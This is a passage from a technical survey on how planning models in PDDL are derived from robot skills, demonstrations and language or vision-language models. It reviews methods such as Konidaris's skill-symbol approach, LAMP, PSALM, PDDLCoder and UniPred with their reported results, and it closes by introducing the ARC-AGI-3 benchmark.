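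Most skills of a robot with arms change only part of the world. Picking up a bottle moves the arm and the bottle but leaves the cupboard door alone. For such a skill the condition applies only to the variables that change, and

image(X, A) = end(A) ∩ rest(X, A),

where rest(X, A) is what remains of X after dropping every restriction on those variables. This closely resembles the STRIPS rule used for Delivery, and STRIPS-style planning tacitly assumes skills of this kind.

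The end state may vary a little with the starting state, as long as the variation never affects which skills can follow. A hand that approaches a button from the left may stop slightly to the left of it, which is fine if the robot can press the button from there. The end states of other skills vary too much. The hand's position after a grasp can depend on the height of the shelf, and whether the grasp is possible at all depends on the exact arrangement of objects in front of the robot. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), which starts with predicates that people supply and learns skills for them, argues against relying on skills to meet this condition.

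For the delivery robot with the weak gripper, the start set of pick contains only states in which the parcel is light enough to lift. A symbol for that set therefore provides the distinction that Delivery lacked, without anyone having to come up with the concept "liftable". But the method assumes that the robot's readings show everything relevant. If the heavy parcel and the light one produce the same readings, no test on those readings can tell them apart.

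### Two skills on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a line. Skill A ends anywhere between positions 5 and 6, with every position equally likely, and skill B can start anywhere from 5.5 to 10. The end set [5, 6] does not lie inside the start set [5.5, 10], so the graph has no arrow from A to B and the planner rejects any plan that runs B right after A. It would still reject such a plan if B could start anywhere from 5.01 to 10, although the plan would then work 99 times in 100.

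The probabilistic version of the method replaces the end set with a probability density p(x), and the start set with a function b(x) that gives the probability that B can start at x. Here p is 1 between 5 and 6 and 0 elsewhere, and b is 1 between 5.5 and 10 and 0 elsewhere. The probability that the robot can go on from A to B is

∫ p(x) · b(x) dx = (6 − 5.5) · 1 = 0.5.

If the robot learned the start set from examples, b can fall between 0 and 1 near the boundary, so it also represents uncertainty about where the boundary lies.

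The planner receives these numbers in PPDDL, an extension of PDDL with probabilities. PPDDL allows an action to have several possible outcomes, but it has no way to state that a precondition holds with a probability of one half. Konidaris and colleagues therefore move the uncertainty into the outcome, with an extra symbol, notfailed, that every action requires:

```
(:action B
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (notfailed) (after-A))
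  :effect (probabilistic
    0.5 (and (after-B) (not (after-A)))
    0.5 (not (notfailed))))
```

The symbols after-A and after-B stand for the distributions of the robot's positions after skills A and B. Half the time B cannot start, so notfailed becomes false and no later action in the plan is possible.

The estimate of one half is reliable only if the result of A does not depend on where the robot started. Suppose A ends between 5 and 5.5 when the robot comes from the left and between 5.5 and 6 when it comes from the right, and the robot has recorded equal numbers of runs from each side. The combined end positions are still evenly spread, so the model still gives one half, but the true probability is 0 from the left and 1 from the right. The robot has to split A into two skills, one for each direction, before it estimates anything.

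The calculation also covers only a fixed sequence of skills. Suppose A can start again from wherever it stopped, and the robot repeats A up to twice if it finds that B can't start. It then reaches a position where B can start with probability 7/8. Evaluating such a plan requires the distribution of positions after a failed attempt, which here runs from 5 to 5.5. Konidaris and colleagues left such conditional plans for later work.

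### From experience to a model

To collect data, the robot runs its skills many times. It records which skills could start in each state it visited, and the states before and after every run. A program then builds the model in five steps:

1. It splits the runs of each skill according to which variables changed and where the run ended. If two groups began in much the same states, it merges them into one skill with two possible outcomes, whose probabilities come from the number of runs in each group.
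2. For each resulting skill, it trains a classifier that estimates the probability that the skill can start in a given state. It also fits a distribution to the final values of the variables that changed.
3. It groups the variables into factors. Two variables belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them, as with the horizontal and vertical position of a key.
4. It creates one symbol for each factor in each end distribution, provided that the factors vary independently, and merges symbols that are nearly identical. Factors that depend on each other need a symbol for every combination, so their number can grow exponentially.
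5. For each skill, it tries combinations of symbols, draws sample states that fit each combination, and uses the classifier to estimate how often the skill could start. Combinations with a high enough probability become preconditions.

The planner needs only the finished PPDDL file, but the robot keeps the distributions to work out which symbols are true of its current sensor readings. LOCM and SIFT did not link their predicates to a camera in this way.

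### A playroom, a game and a robot

Konidaris and colleagues tried the method in three settings:

| | Playroom | Treasure Game | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing a state | 33 | 9 | 30 |
| Skills supplied | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Source of the planning model | Start and end sets written by hand | 4,000 runs of skills | 167 runs of skills |
| Symbols in the model | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Planning time in milliseconds | 2.0–2.8 | 35–181 | 4–5 |

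The simulated playroom contains a light switch, a bell, a ball, two buttons and a monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker that it can move over the objects. To make the monkey cry out, it has to throw the ball at the bell while the music is on and the light is off, but it needs the light on to find the button for the music. A standard planner found a 13-action plan that works however the objects are arranged. A simple planner that worked directly with the sets instead of symbols took about a thousand times as long.

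This experiment tested only the translation into PDDL, because people had written the start and end sets. The researchers also had the agent learn these sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples of each. The learned sets looked right but were unsuitable for planning. The skill that moves the hand to a button stops within 0.05 units of it, and pressing the button requires the hand to be within the same distance. If the learned end set for reaching is even slightly too wide, or the learned start set for pressing is slightly too narrow, the planner rules out pressing the button after reaching for it. This problem was a main reason for the probabilistic version.

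In the Treasure Game, a character has to fetch a key, open a door, collect some treasure and return to the top of the screen. After 4,000 runs of randomly chosen skills, the program had split the nine skills into 39 narrower ones. The learned probabilities were close to the real ones where these are known. For example, a handle turns fully in 80% of attempts, and the model estimated 79.5%. The complete task took at least 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 individual movements, and the planner needed 181 milliseconds. Many of the model's 345 action rules covered impossible situations, such as climbing down a ladder from inside a block of concrete, but these rules do no harm as long as the character never gets into those situations.

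The robot, named Anathema Device, had two arms and a depth camera. It worked in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a water bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. Its skills were driving to the cupboard or the cooler, opening and closing each of them, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. The program produced 12 actions, with separate versions of picking up and putting down for the two containers. It also produced 12 symbols, which represent facts such as whether the robot is at the cooler and whether the cupboard is open. No symbol represents the bottle being in the cupboard, because the bottle must be there if it is neither in the cooler nor in the gripper.

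To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler, then drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, and opened the cupboard door before going back for the bottle. This order was necessary because the robot needed both grippers free to open the cupboard, the open door would have blocked the light switch, and the bright light would have prevented the camera from finding the place to put the bottle. The model contained all three facts as preconditions.

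The model also contained errors. A fault in compressing the robot's camera data made it appear that driving to the cupboard could turn the light off, so the model gave this a probability of 4%. In one of 13 attempts to open the cooler, the lid actually did bounce shut, and the model gave that action an 8% chance of failure. With so few runs, a single observation can noticeably change the model's probabilities, whether it is real or false.

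The researchers helped the robot in several ways. Its skills used printed markers to locate handles and the bottle, though the program that learned the symbols did not use them. When the cupboard door hid the bottle, hand-written code filled in what the camera had last seen. The researchers also chose the 167 runs by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. They tested the method on two planning problems, so the experiment shows that it can work on a real robot but gives little idea of how often it would.

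In *An Empirical Study of Grounding PPDDL Plans for AI-Driven Robots*, Beraldo, Oddi and Rasconi used the same procedure to extend a hand-written model. Their simulated service robot carries objects through an office where people may stand in its way. The initial model omits some situations, such as a blocked doorway, and the procedure turns the robot's successes and failures into additional symbols. The results are preliminary but suggest that a few samples of each skill are enough to produce consistent symbols.

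### Symbols for other rooms and objects

The models from the 2018 experiments are propositional, with symbols for facts such as the bottle being in that particular cooler. If the delivery robot handled 20 packages in ten rooms, it would have to learn pick separately for each of the 200 combinations of package and room, trying each several times. But the room rarely affects the result of picking up a package, and the package in the gripper rarely affects the result of driving to a room.

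*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) addressed the first kind of repetition with symbols that describe the world from the agent's point of view. A symbol such as "a door is in front of me" applies in any building, so the robot does not have to relearn how to use a door in each one. The symbol is not enough for planning on its own, however, because it does not distinguish a door that leads to a store room from an identical one that leads to the street. The robot still has to learn where the doors of each building lead.

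*Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) extends the framework to symbols centred on objects, which remove the second kind of repetition. In several domains, agents with portable symbols needed less experience and could reuse them for a variety of tasks.

An earlier method by Emre Ugur and Justus Piater, which Konidaris and colleagues discuss, also generalised over objects. Their robot applied each skill to various objects, grouped the resulting changes, and classed together objects that responded alike. A robot that did this with a weak gripper might well put heavy and light parcels into different classes, and so come close to discovering the predicate liftable. But people had to identify the objects and supply the relations between them, and the method did not guarantee that the model would evaluate plans correctly.

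### The choice of skills

The main objection to deriving symbols from skills is that whoever supplies the skills has already chosen the abstraction. Before the robot Anathema Device recorded anything, its programmers had decided that bottles, lids and switches were worth acting on. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves around a single room. It needs symbols for the walls if its skills take it to the middle of each wall, but symbols for corners and doors if its skills make it follow a wall until it reaches a corner or a door.

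The objection is correct about how the robot's behaviour divides into units, but less convincing about when those units can be combined. None of the skill programs contained the rule that an open cupboard door blocks the switch. Modellers easily leave out such facts, and the robot learned this one from experience, though with help from people who knew the task and chose its practice runs.

It is also more reasonable to ask people for skills than for predicates. A robot needs skills to carry out any plan, whoever wrote the model, so using them to derive symbols adds little work. An engineer can test a skill by running it, but Konidaris and colleagues point out that no comparable test exists for a set of symbols. These advantages don't help if people supply the wrong skills for the robot's environment. For example, a robot that can only push and lift will not form a symbol for whether a jar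 is screwed shut.

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) describes a robot that acquires its own skills through "intrinsically motivated" learning, which means exploring and practising without being given a task. The system combines GRAIL, a program that discovers goals and learns skills for reaching them, with the 2018 procedure, which turns those skills into a symbolic model. The experiments examined how the procedure's way of generalising from data affected the model's completeness and quality. They did not yet use planning to help the robot acquire further skills.

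Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposed a loop in which a robot builds symbols from its skills, looks for new skills in the simpler world those symbols describe, and then builds symbols again. Each round makes the skills and the states more abstract. For the loop to produce good plans, the skills must also fit together. Ideally, each skill can start in many states and ends in only a few, all of them states where the skills that should follow can start. Choosing skills by curiosity alone does not particularly favor skills like these.

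Other systems learn from demonstrations. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) presents one that finds relational symbols in raw recordings of a task and then trains a neural network for each step of the resulting plans. The symbols determine the skills, which reverses the order of the 2018 method.

*From Real World to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava, 2025) describes LAMP, a system that invents both predicates and high-level actions from a small set of demonstrations. The recordings have no labels or marks showing where one action ends and the next begins. For each pair of object types, LAMP uses the relative positions of objects to find the regions that matter in the demonstrations. For example, a gripper often has its fingers around a plank. Each region becomes a predicate with two variables, which is true when one object is in that region relative to the other. Other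 predicates record whether a region still has room for another object.

LAMP then rewrites each demonstration as a series of symbolic states. Steps that change the same predicates in the same way become one action, with those changes as its effects. LAMP finds the action's preconditions much as SAM does, but removes some that look accidental. To carry out an action, the system picks a position inside the region that the action should reach, and a motion planner computes a collision-free movement to it. The regions thus partly replace the supplied skills of the 2018 method. If planning fails, LAMP looks for a missing relation and learns its actions again.

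One set of tests used 50 new tasks in each of three domains:

| Domain | Demonstrations | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Predicates | Actions | Tasks solved | Seconds to plan | Seconds to compute movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving in a café | 500 | 1 | 3–8 | 22 | 12 | 100% | 0.17 | 658 |
| Building with planks | 50 | 1–2 | 3–24 | 24 | 12 | 100% | 1.92 | 93 |
| Packing cans | 50 | 1 | 2–4 | 8 | 5 | 96% | 0.11 | 477 |

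The learned models did about as well as models an expert had written, though about half of the demonstrations were random movements that achieved no goal. With a fifth of the demonstrations, LAMP solved almost nothing, but with two fifths it solved over 90% of the tasks in every domain. Shah and colleagues report success with up to 18 times as many objects as in training. In the table, computing the movements took from about 50 to over 4,000 times as long as choosing the actions.

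In the plank domain, LAMP learned from a gripper without an arm and then planned for a real type of robot with a jointed arm. The predicates carried over because they describe positions relative to the gripper, while the motion planner handles the arm. People can also interpret many of the predicates, such as one that is true when two planks are parallel. However, the researchers, not the system, supplied the readable names on the project's page, *From the Real World to Logic and Back* (2025).

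The original objection does not apply to LAMP, because nobody gives it a list of skills. But people still supply the types of objects, their exact positions, the motion planner and the demonstrations, and they have fixed the form a predicate can take. None of LAMP's predicates could distinguish a heavy parcel from a light one of the same size before the delivery robot lifts it, because both can be in exactly the same position relative to the gripper. The robot with GRAIL depends less on people in one respect, because it chooses what to practise and could learn through practice that some lifts fail. To turn those failures into a symbol, however, it would still need a sensor whose readings differ between the two parcels before the lift.

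## Language and vision models as authors of planning models

A pretrained language model is another possible source of a planner's knowledge, besides experts, logs and a robot's own practice. It is a neural network trained to predict text, using an enormous collection that includes manuals, recipes and PDDL files. It has never controlled a robot, but it can write down what must be true before a robot picks up a parcel. This is promising because modellers easily leave out obvious facts, many of which appear in a large enough collection of text.

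Vision-language models accept images as well as text. They can propose a predicate and then judge from a photograph whether it holds.

### GPT-4 as the modeller

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write PDDL one action at a time. Each prompt contained instructions, two sample actions from another domain, a description of the new domain and the action, and a list of the predicates defined so far. The list started empty, so GPT-4 invented every predicate, and it had to explain each one in English. People listed the actions and described them, usually with some physical constraints, such as a household robot having only one arm.

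After the last action, the program went through all the actions again with the full list of predicates, because an early action may depend on a predicate that GPT-4 has no reason to define until later. For example, GPT-4 might write the schema for taking food out of a fridge before it reaches the action of opening a door.

The three test domains had 41 actions. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's models of these actions, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350. Three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, and VAL, a standard program for checking PDDL files and plans, reported them. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. People described these in ordinary English, for instance that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages. Two of the three extra messages dealt with new errors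 it had introduced while correcting old ones.

The standard planner Fast Downward then used the corrected models on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks. It solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks, failing only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goals. GPT-4 solved 15% and none when it planned on its own, and 48% and 33% when VAL checked its plans against the corrected models and returned the errors. These results justify using a planner for the search, but they don't measure how well the models would have worked before people corrected them.

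### Correction by acting

*Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human critic with a simulator. Its system, PSALM, repairs a planning model by acting, as EXPO did in 1992, but GPT-4-Turbo writes the first draft. People supply the predicates, the action names and parameters, and one problem instance. The language model proposes a sequence of actions, the simulator carries it out until an action fails, and the language model revises the preconditions and effects. A planner then uses the revised model to make a plan, and the process ends if that plan reaches the goal in the simulator.

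PSALM keeps a degree of belief in every proposed precondition and effect. The first proposal sets it to 1, and each later round changes it to

p′ = 0.8 · p + 0.2 · x,

where x is 1 if the language model proposes the same line again and 0 if it does not. A line that appears once and never again drops to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 over the next three rounds, and PSALM includes it in the trial model with that probability. Beliefs stop decaying for lines that a simple program can read directly from the simulator's output.

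PSALM recovered every precondition and effect in seven competition domains, and the planner solved all 20 tasks in each. The unrepaired drafts contained between 41% and 70% of the correct lines, but with them the planner solved only 5% of the tasks in one domain and none in the other six. An earlier method got 80% of the lines right in the tyre-changing domain but solved none of the tasks.

The simulator made repair much easier than it would be for a robot. Its error messages identified a precondition the failed action had violated, it reported every change of state, and it returned to the starting position after each failure. A robot that drops a vase gets no such message and can't restore the vase to try again. Zhu and colleagues also found that the language model helped mainly by reducing the number of actions and restarts. Much of the planning model's correctness came from the simulator's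 feedback.

### Writing whole models in 2026

Most recent work tries to do without human corrections. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system of that name and a demanding test for it, NL-pddlgym, which has 711 problems in 23 domains. The prompt names the actions and objects and describes the initial state and the goal, but leaves out the predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects. Some of the text still describes a precondition in words. In the Ring and Peg domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, the description says that the arm must move to a peg before it can pick up a ring there.

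A problem counts as solved only if the plan works in a simulator that the system could not consult while writing. Every action must be possible when it is executed, and the goal must hold at the end.

PDDLCoder works much like a programming assistant. A language model creates and edits the PDDL files and decides for itself when to call a syntax checker or a planner, for up to 50 steps. It can also send the plan to a reviewer, which is a separate use of the same language model. The reviewer receives the plan and the original description, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. Laule and colleagues tried six openly available language models on 106 problems in four domains:

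| Language model | Elevator | Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 90% | 75% | 93% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 20% | 85% | 63% | 69% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 55% | 47% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 30% | 5% | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weakest language models mostly failed to write valid PDDL, and some repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of steps. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, two earlier methods of generating PDDL solved 45% and 35% of the problems. The same language model solved 75% by reasoning out a plan without a written planning model, though it solved none of the problems with more than 100 objects.

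PDDLCoder writes a new domain model for every problem, so its score doesn't show whether a model written for one problem would work for another. Being able to reuse a model across problems is the main reason for having one.

*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does test whether a generated domain model can be reused. Its system, LLM-DMGR, writes a domain model from one sample problem, and the researchers then try that model on ten others. The prompt is more detailed than NL-pddlgym's, listing each action's parameters and their types and describing what the action changes. A language model produced these descriptions by translating the original PDDL into English, and people checked the translation. The text may therefore follow the structure of the original PDDL more closely than a user's own description would.

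LLM-DMGR first extracts relations such as "robot, at, room" from the text with a grammar parser and looks up the words' meanings in dictionaries. It then writes the actions one by one and checks each for faulty syntax and duplicate predicates. Next, two planners try to solve the sample problem. LLM-DMGR stops if either finds a plan; otherwise, two language-model agents each analyse one planner's output and debate what to change.

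The researchers ran the system on ten competition domains. These are the average shares of problems solved:

| Method | DeepSeek v4 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53% | 71% |
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 86% | 84% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

LLM-DMGR scored 100% in nine of the ten domains. In the tenth, Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails with two hands, it scored 47% and 33%, while every other method scored zero. Both language models are the lighter versions in their families, so stronger ones would probably do better.

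"Solved" has a weaker meaning here than in NL-pddlgym. It means a planner found a plan using the generated model, whether or not the plan would work in the original domain. Liu and colleagues also measured how many of the original preconditions and effects the generated models contained, and found averages between 97% and 99%. But the models written with GPT-5-mini lacked 12% of the effects in the Grippers domain and 15% in Movie, and still scored 100% in both domains. Some of the missing effects may be harmless, but others could make problems easier than they really are without lowering the score.

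### A model that parses, plans and fails

Suppose that in Ring and Peg a blue ring lies on top of a red ring on the green peg, and the goal is to have the red ring on the red peg. A language model might write this schema:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?r - ring ?p - peg)
  :precondition (and (arm-at ?p) (on ?r ?p) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?r) (not (on ?r ?p)) (not (gripper-empty))))
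```

The file parses, and with equally plausible schemas for moving and placing, a planner returns four actions: move to the green peg, pick up the red ring, move to the red peg, and place the ring. The arm can't carry out the second action until it moves the blue ring out of the way, so the task actually takes eight actions. To correct the model, someone has to add a predicate for whether a ring has another on top of it, change both pick and place, and add the order of the rings to the initial state.

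Executing a plan is a better test than finding one, but it can also miss this fault, just as it could miss the faulty move in Delivery. If the goal also puts the blue ring on the blue peg, the faulty model allows the arm to move the rings in either order, and the planner may happen to choose a plan that works because it moves the blue ring first.

Laule and colleagues report that language models often make this mistake in Ring and Peg. When they removed the reviewer from PDDLCoder, success in that domain fell from 93% to 40%. Across all four domains, the planner still found plans for 101 of the 106 problems, which would be a score of 95% by the standard Liu and colleagues used. Only 73 of those plans worked in the simulator, for a score of 69%.

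GPT-4 had made a similar error in 2023. Its schema for picking up an object from a piece of furniture did not account for anything stacked on top of the object, even though the model had already defined the necessary predicates for another action. A language model can still omit an obvious fact, as a person can, even though text is a good source of such facts.

### Translating the task

Even with a perfect domain model, each task needs its own problem instance. Two other studies from 2026 test language models only on writing this instance, given the correct domain model and a description of the task.

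In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created NL-PDDL-Bench, which contains about 460,000 solvable problems from 13 domains. They used fixed templates to turn the PDDL into English. Their measures include the shares of generated files that parse and that a planner can solve, and how closely the facts and plans match a reference. They trained four small language models on such problems, then used error messages from the planner to guide up to five repairs.

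For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of files that parsed rose from 76% to 85%, while the share that a planner could solve rose from 10% to 81%. But training lowered the share of solvable files for gpt-oss-20b from 38% to 30%, and repair only brought it back to 38%. A typical faulty file left out the connection between two locations, so a truck could not reach its destination, an error that is obvious at once because the planner finds no plan.

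Errors that leave a problem solvable are harder to detect. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain model, led to a valid plan and satisfied a language model acting as critic. They then compared the files with reference versions that the system had not seen. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 without a sample problem in the prompt:

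| Problems | GPT-5.5: accepted | GPT-5.5: matched reference | Opus 4.7: accepted | Opus 4.7: matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, compared by meaning | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite, compared line by line | 100% | 67% | 93% | 61% |
| Problems with durations or quantities, compared line by line | 98% | 7% | 93% | 25% |

The low figures in the last two rows exaggerate the problem, because two files can contain different lines and still describe the same task. With one sample problem in the prompt, GPT-5.5 matched 98% of the references in the second row, which suggests that many mismatches were differences in convention. The first row is better evidence, because four of GPT-5.5's 59 files there passed every check but described a different problem from the one intended.

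Rosa and colleagues also checked the critic's verdicts on 24 files by hand. The critic agreed with them on 13, accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model might well do better, but these results suggest that a critic's approval is weak evidence that a file is right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

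Competition domains have been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on their PDDL files and could score well by reproducing them. None of these studies measured this directly, but the 2023 results hint at it. Logistics and Tyreworld come from the planning competitions, while the household domain had its own set of 22 skills and stricter physical constraints than the usual household tests. GPT-4 made about four errors per 100 parameters, preconditions and effects in each of the competition domains and about 20 per 100 in the household domain. The household domain was also more complicated, so memorization may explain only part of the difference.

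Laule and colleagues provide a more recent test with Ring and Peg, a domain they created for their benchmark that, to their knowledge, had not been public before. PDDLCoder with DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 28 of its 30 problems, about the same share as in Elevator and Satellite and a larger share than in Hanoi. This is good evidence that the language model did more than recall a file, but it comes from only one domain, which closely resembles older ones about stacking blocks and moving disks.

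Renaming everything in a domain is another way to test whether language models rely on memory. Jiang and colleagues used 600 problems from a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, which replaces the usual names with unrelated words. Among the language models that planned directly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-5.2 solved 6%, Claude 4.6 solved 61% and GLM-5 solved 82%. The researchers' trained version of Llama, which wrote the problem files for a planner, reached 87%. Here, too, it received the domain model, so the test does not show whether a language model can write one for a renamed domain.

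Such a test would also be hard to interpret. A language model relies heavily on names, which make no difference to a planner. It can infer from "pick" that the hand must be empty, but can infer nothing from "a2" unless the description explains the action. Renaming therefore keeps the model from using general knowledge as well as any memory of the file. New domains with ordinary names, like Ring and Peg, better separate general knowledge from memory, and the field needs more of them.

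### Predicates that a robot can see

A robot also has to determine which predicates are true of what its camera shows. Pix2Pred uses a vision-language model to propose predicates from sample images and later judge whether each one holds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* that Pix2Pred struggled in cluttered scenes. Without carefully written prompts, it failed to propose that the robot's hand must be empty, and it labelled the same relations inconsistently.

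UniPred uses a language model only to make proposals and uses data to choose among them. People provide demonstrations, the types of objects, a set of skills with typed parameters, and any predicates that appear in goals or never change. From these, GPT-4o proposes further predicates and predicts whether each skill makes each one true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. UniPred then trains a small neural network to recognise each predicate from images of the objects.

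Nobody labels the images. The proposed effects take the place of labels, with t = 1 for a skill that makes a fact true, −1 for one that makes it false and 0 for no change. When t is 1 or −1, the network's outputs before and after the skill should be

((1 − t)/2, (1 + t)/2),

which means 0 then 1 for an added fact and 1 then 0 for a deleted one. When t is 0, the two outputs should be equal.

Suppose the delivery robot picks up a parcel, moves and drops it in a demonstration, and GPT-4o proposes a predicate that pick deletes, move leaves unchanged and drop adds. The network should then output 1 before the pick, 0 after it, 0 after the move and 1 after the drop. It can learn to do this by recognising an empty hand. If GPT-4o instead proposes that both pick and drop delete the predicate, the network must output 1 for the image just before the drop. But the same image comes just after the move,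 where the output must still be 0. No network can give both outputs for the same image, so the training error stays high. UniPred reports that error to GPT-4o, which proposes something else.

SIFT rules out candidates by the same reasoning, but it lists every candidate and works from a log. UniPred tries the language model's guesses first and also learns to recognise the facts in images.

Predicates that pass this test may still be useless for planning. UniPred therefore adds them to the model one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helps a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with little search. It also considers combinations such as "no toy is on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table. Picking up a toy makes that true only if it was the last toy on the table, so the fact can't be a fixed effect of any skill. UniPred computes such facts from the simpler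 predicates after each step.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on photographs of two real settings, with 20 demonstrations for each. The table shows how often each method produced a workable plan for new tasks:

| Method | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| IVNTR, with UniPred's method of selecting predicates | 90% | 96% |
| Pix2Pred, with predicates from the researchers | 33% | 18% |
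| Pix2Pred, with those predicates and some correct labels | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-4o planning from images, with detailed hand-written advice | 11% | 30% |

IVNTR learns predicates from the same kind of data without a language model, and its results are nearly as good as UniPred's. In simulation, UniPred learned three to four times faster. The language model thus mainly shortens the search for good predicates, while the demonstrations determine which ones are right. Across four simulated domains, the full system solved 94% of new tasks, compared with 25% when it used only a single draft from the language model.

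In tests on a real robot, a task scored 1 if it succeeded on the first attempt, one half on the second and one third on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person who chose each action for the same robot, with the same skills and perception, scored 0.87 and 0.95.

UniPred could not have invented the predicate "liftable" for the robot with the weak gripper, because it learns only predicates that some skill changes, and carrying a parcel does not change whether the robot can lift it. A language model might suggest it, since GPT-4 came up with "pickupable" in the 2023 household domain. But neither text nor a photograph shows how much a particular worn gripper can hold.

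### Checking the plan against a demonstration

*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) needs only one demonstration per task. Its inputs are images and recorded positions from that demonstration, a short task description, the object names and a list of action names. A vision-language model writes both the domain model and the problem instance.

In the first round of checks, which covers the files, a parser looks for syntax errors and a planner looks for a plan. The vision-language model compares the initial state with the first image and the plan with the task description. In the second round, a simulated robot carries out the plan. If it succeeds, the program finds, for each action, the part of the demonstration with the most similar gripper motion. The vision-language model then judges the action's preconditions and effects in the images from both the simulation and the demonstration. It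 can also call tools that measure distances and retrieve earlier facts, because a photograph may not show whether a gripper is holding a nut. Any disagreement leads to a correction.

These checks matter in a task such as an oil change, where the engine's oil cap is fastened at the start and must be fastened at the end. If the goal contains only that fact, it is already met, and the planner correctly returns a plan with no actions. The model must include a fact that no single image shows, such as whether the robot has opened the cap.

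Kamale and Berenson ran six simulated tasks ten times each. The results with GPT-5.5 were:

| Version | Found a feasible plan, all tasks | Did the demonstrated task, all tasks | Did the demonstrated task, oil change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the PDDL | 82% | 55% | 0% |
| After checking the files | 97% | 77% | 30% |
| After executing and comparing as well | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 planning directly, with step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 78% | 60% |

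After the checks on the files, about a fifth of all runs still produced a plan that did not do the demonstrated task. Most of these errors were found only through execution and comparison. The corrections could also make the files worse. In the longest kitchen task, the planner found a plan in every run before the second round of checks, but in only nine out of ten afterwards.

PDDL-ART's model covers only the task in the demonstration, so someone has to demonstrate each new task. LAMP, which derives its symbols from recorded movements, needed more data, with 50 or more demonstrations in each domain, but could plan for new tasks with more objects.

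### Who checks the model

Language models have made a first draft of a planning model much easier to produce. The draft still has to be checked, and every method described here relies on something that people provided for checking it. Guan and colleagues had students who knew PDDL, UniPred and PDDL-ART have demonstrations, and PSALM and NL-pddlgym have simulators that run on hand-written PDDL models of the same domains. Testing against these simulators is a sensible way to measure progress, but it means that the correct model already existed. In a domain that nobody has modelled, drafts have to be tested in the real world, where errors can have serious consequences.

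A robot's own attempts could replace most of the expert's checking where failure does little harm, as in a practice kitchen, but not on a spacecraft. One round of testing for Remote Agent's planner took about six weeks, and writing constraints faster would have saved little of that time.

Someone reading a generated model can judge each line, but the most damaging error may be a missing line, such as the condition that no other ring lies on top. The chemist in the DENDRAL project noticed missing rules when the program gave a wrong answer. People who check generated models would probably notice more omissions if they looked at plans for awkward cases as well as at the schemas.

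Language models may change the kind of expert needed more than they reduce the need for one. The Remote Agent team wanted tools that would let spacecraft engineers write models directly. A language model that explains PDDL in English and turns English corrections back into PDDL comes close to such a tool, and it could make the planning specialist unnecessary for many domains. But the 2023 experiment did not test this, because the people who found GPT-4's errors were planning specialists.

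## ARC-AGI-3: acting in environments that come without a model

The systems described so far all produce a model for a planner. An agent that could act well in unfamiliar environments without a model would have little use for them. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark can test whether an agent needs an explicit model, because it places the agent in a video game with no rules provided and nobody to ask, much like Asai and Fukunaga's lone spacecraft.

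### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games, 25 of them public. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes their common format. At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a series of such grids when something moves across the screen. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing happens between its turns. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. A language model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and what will happen to its reply.

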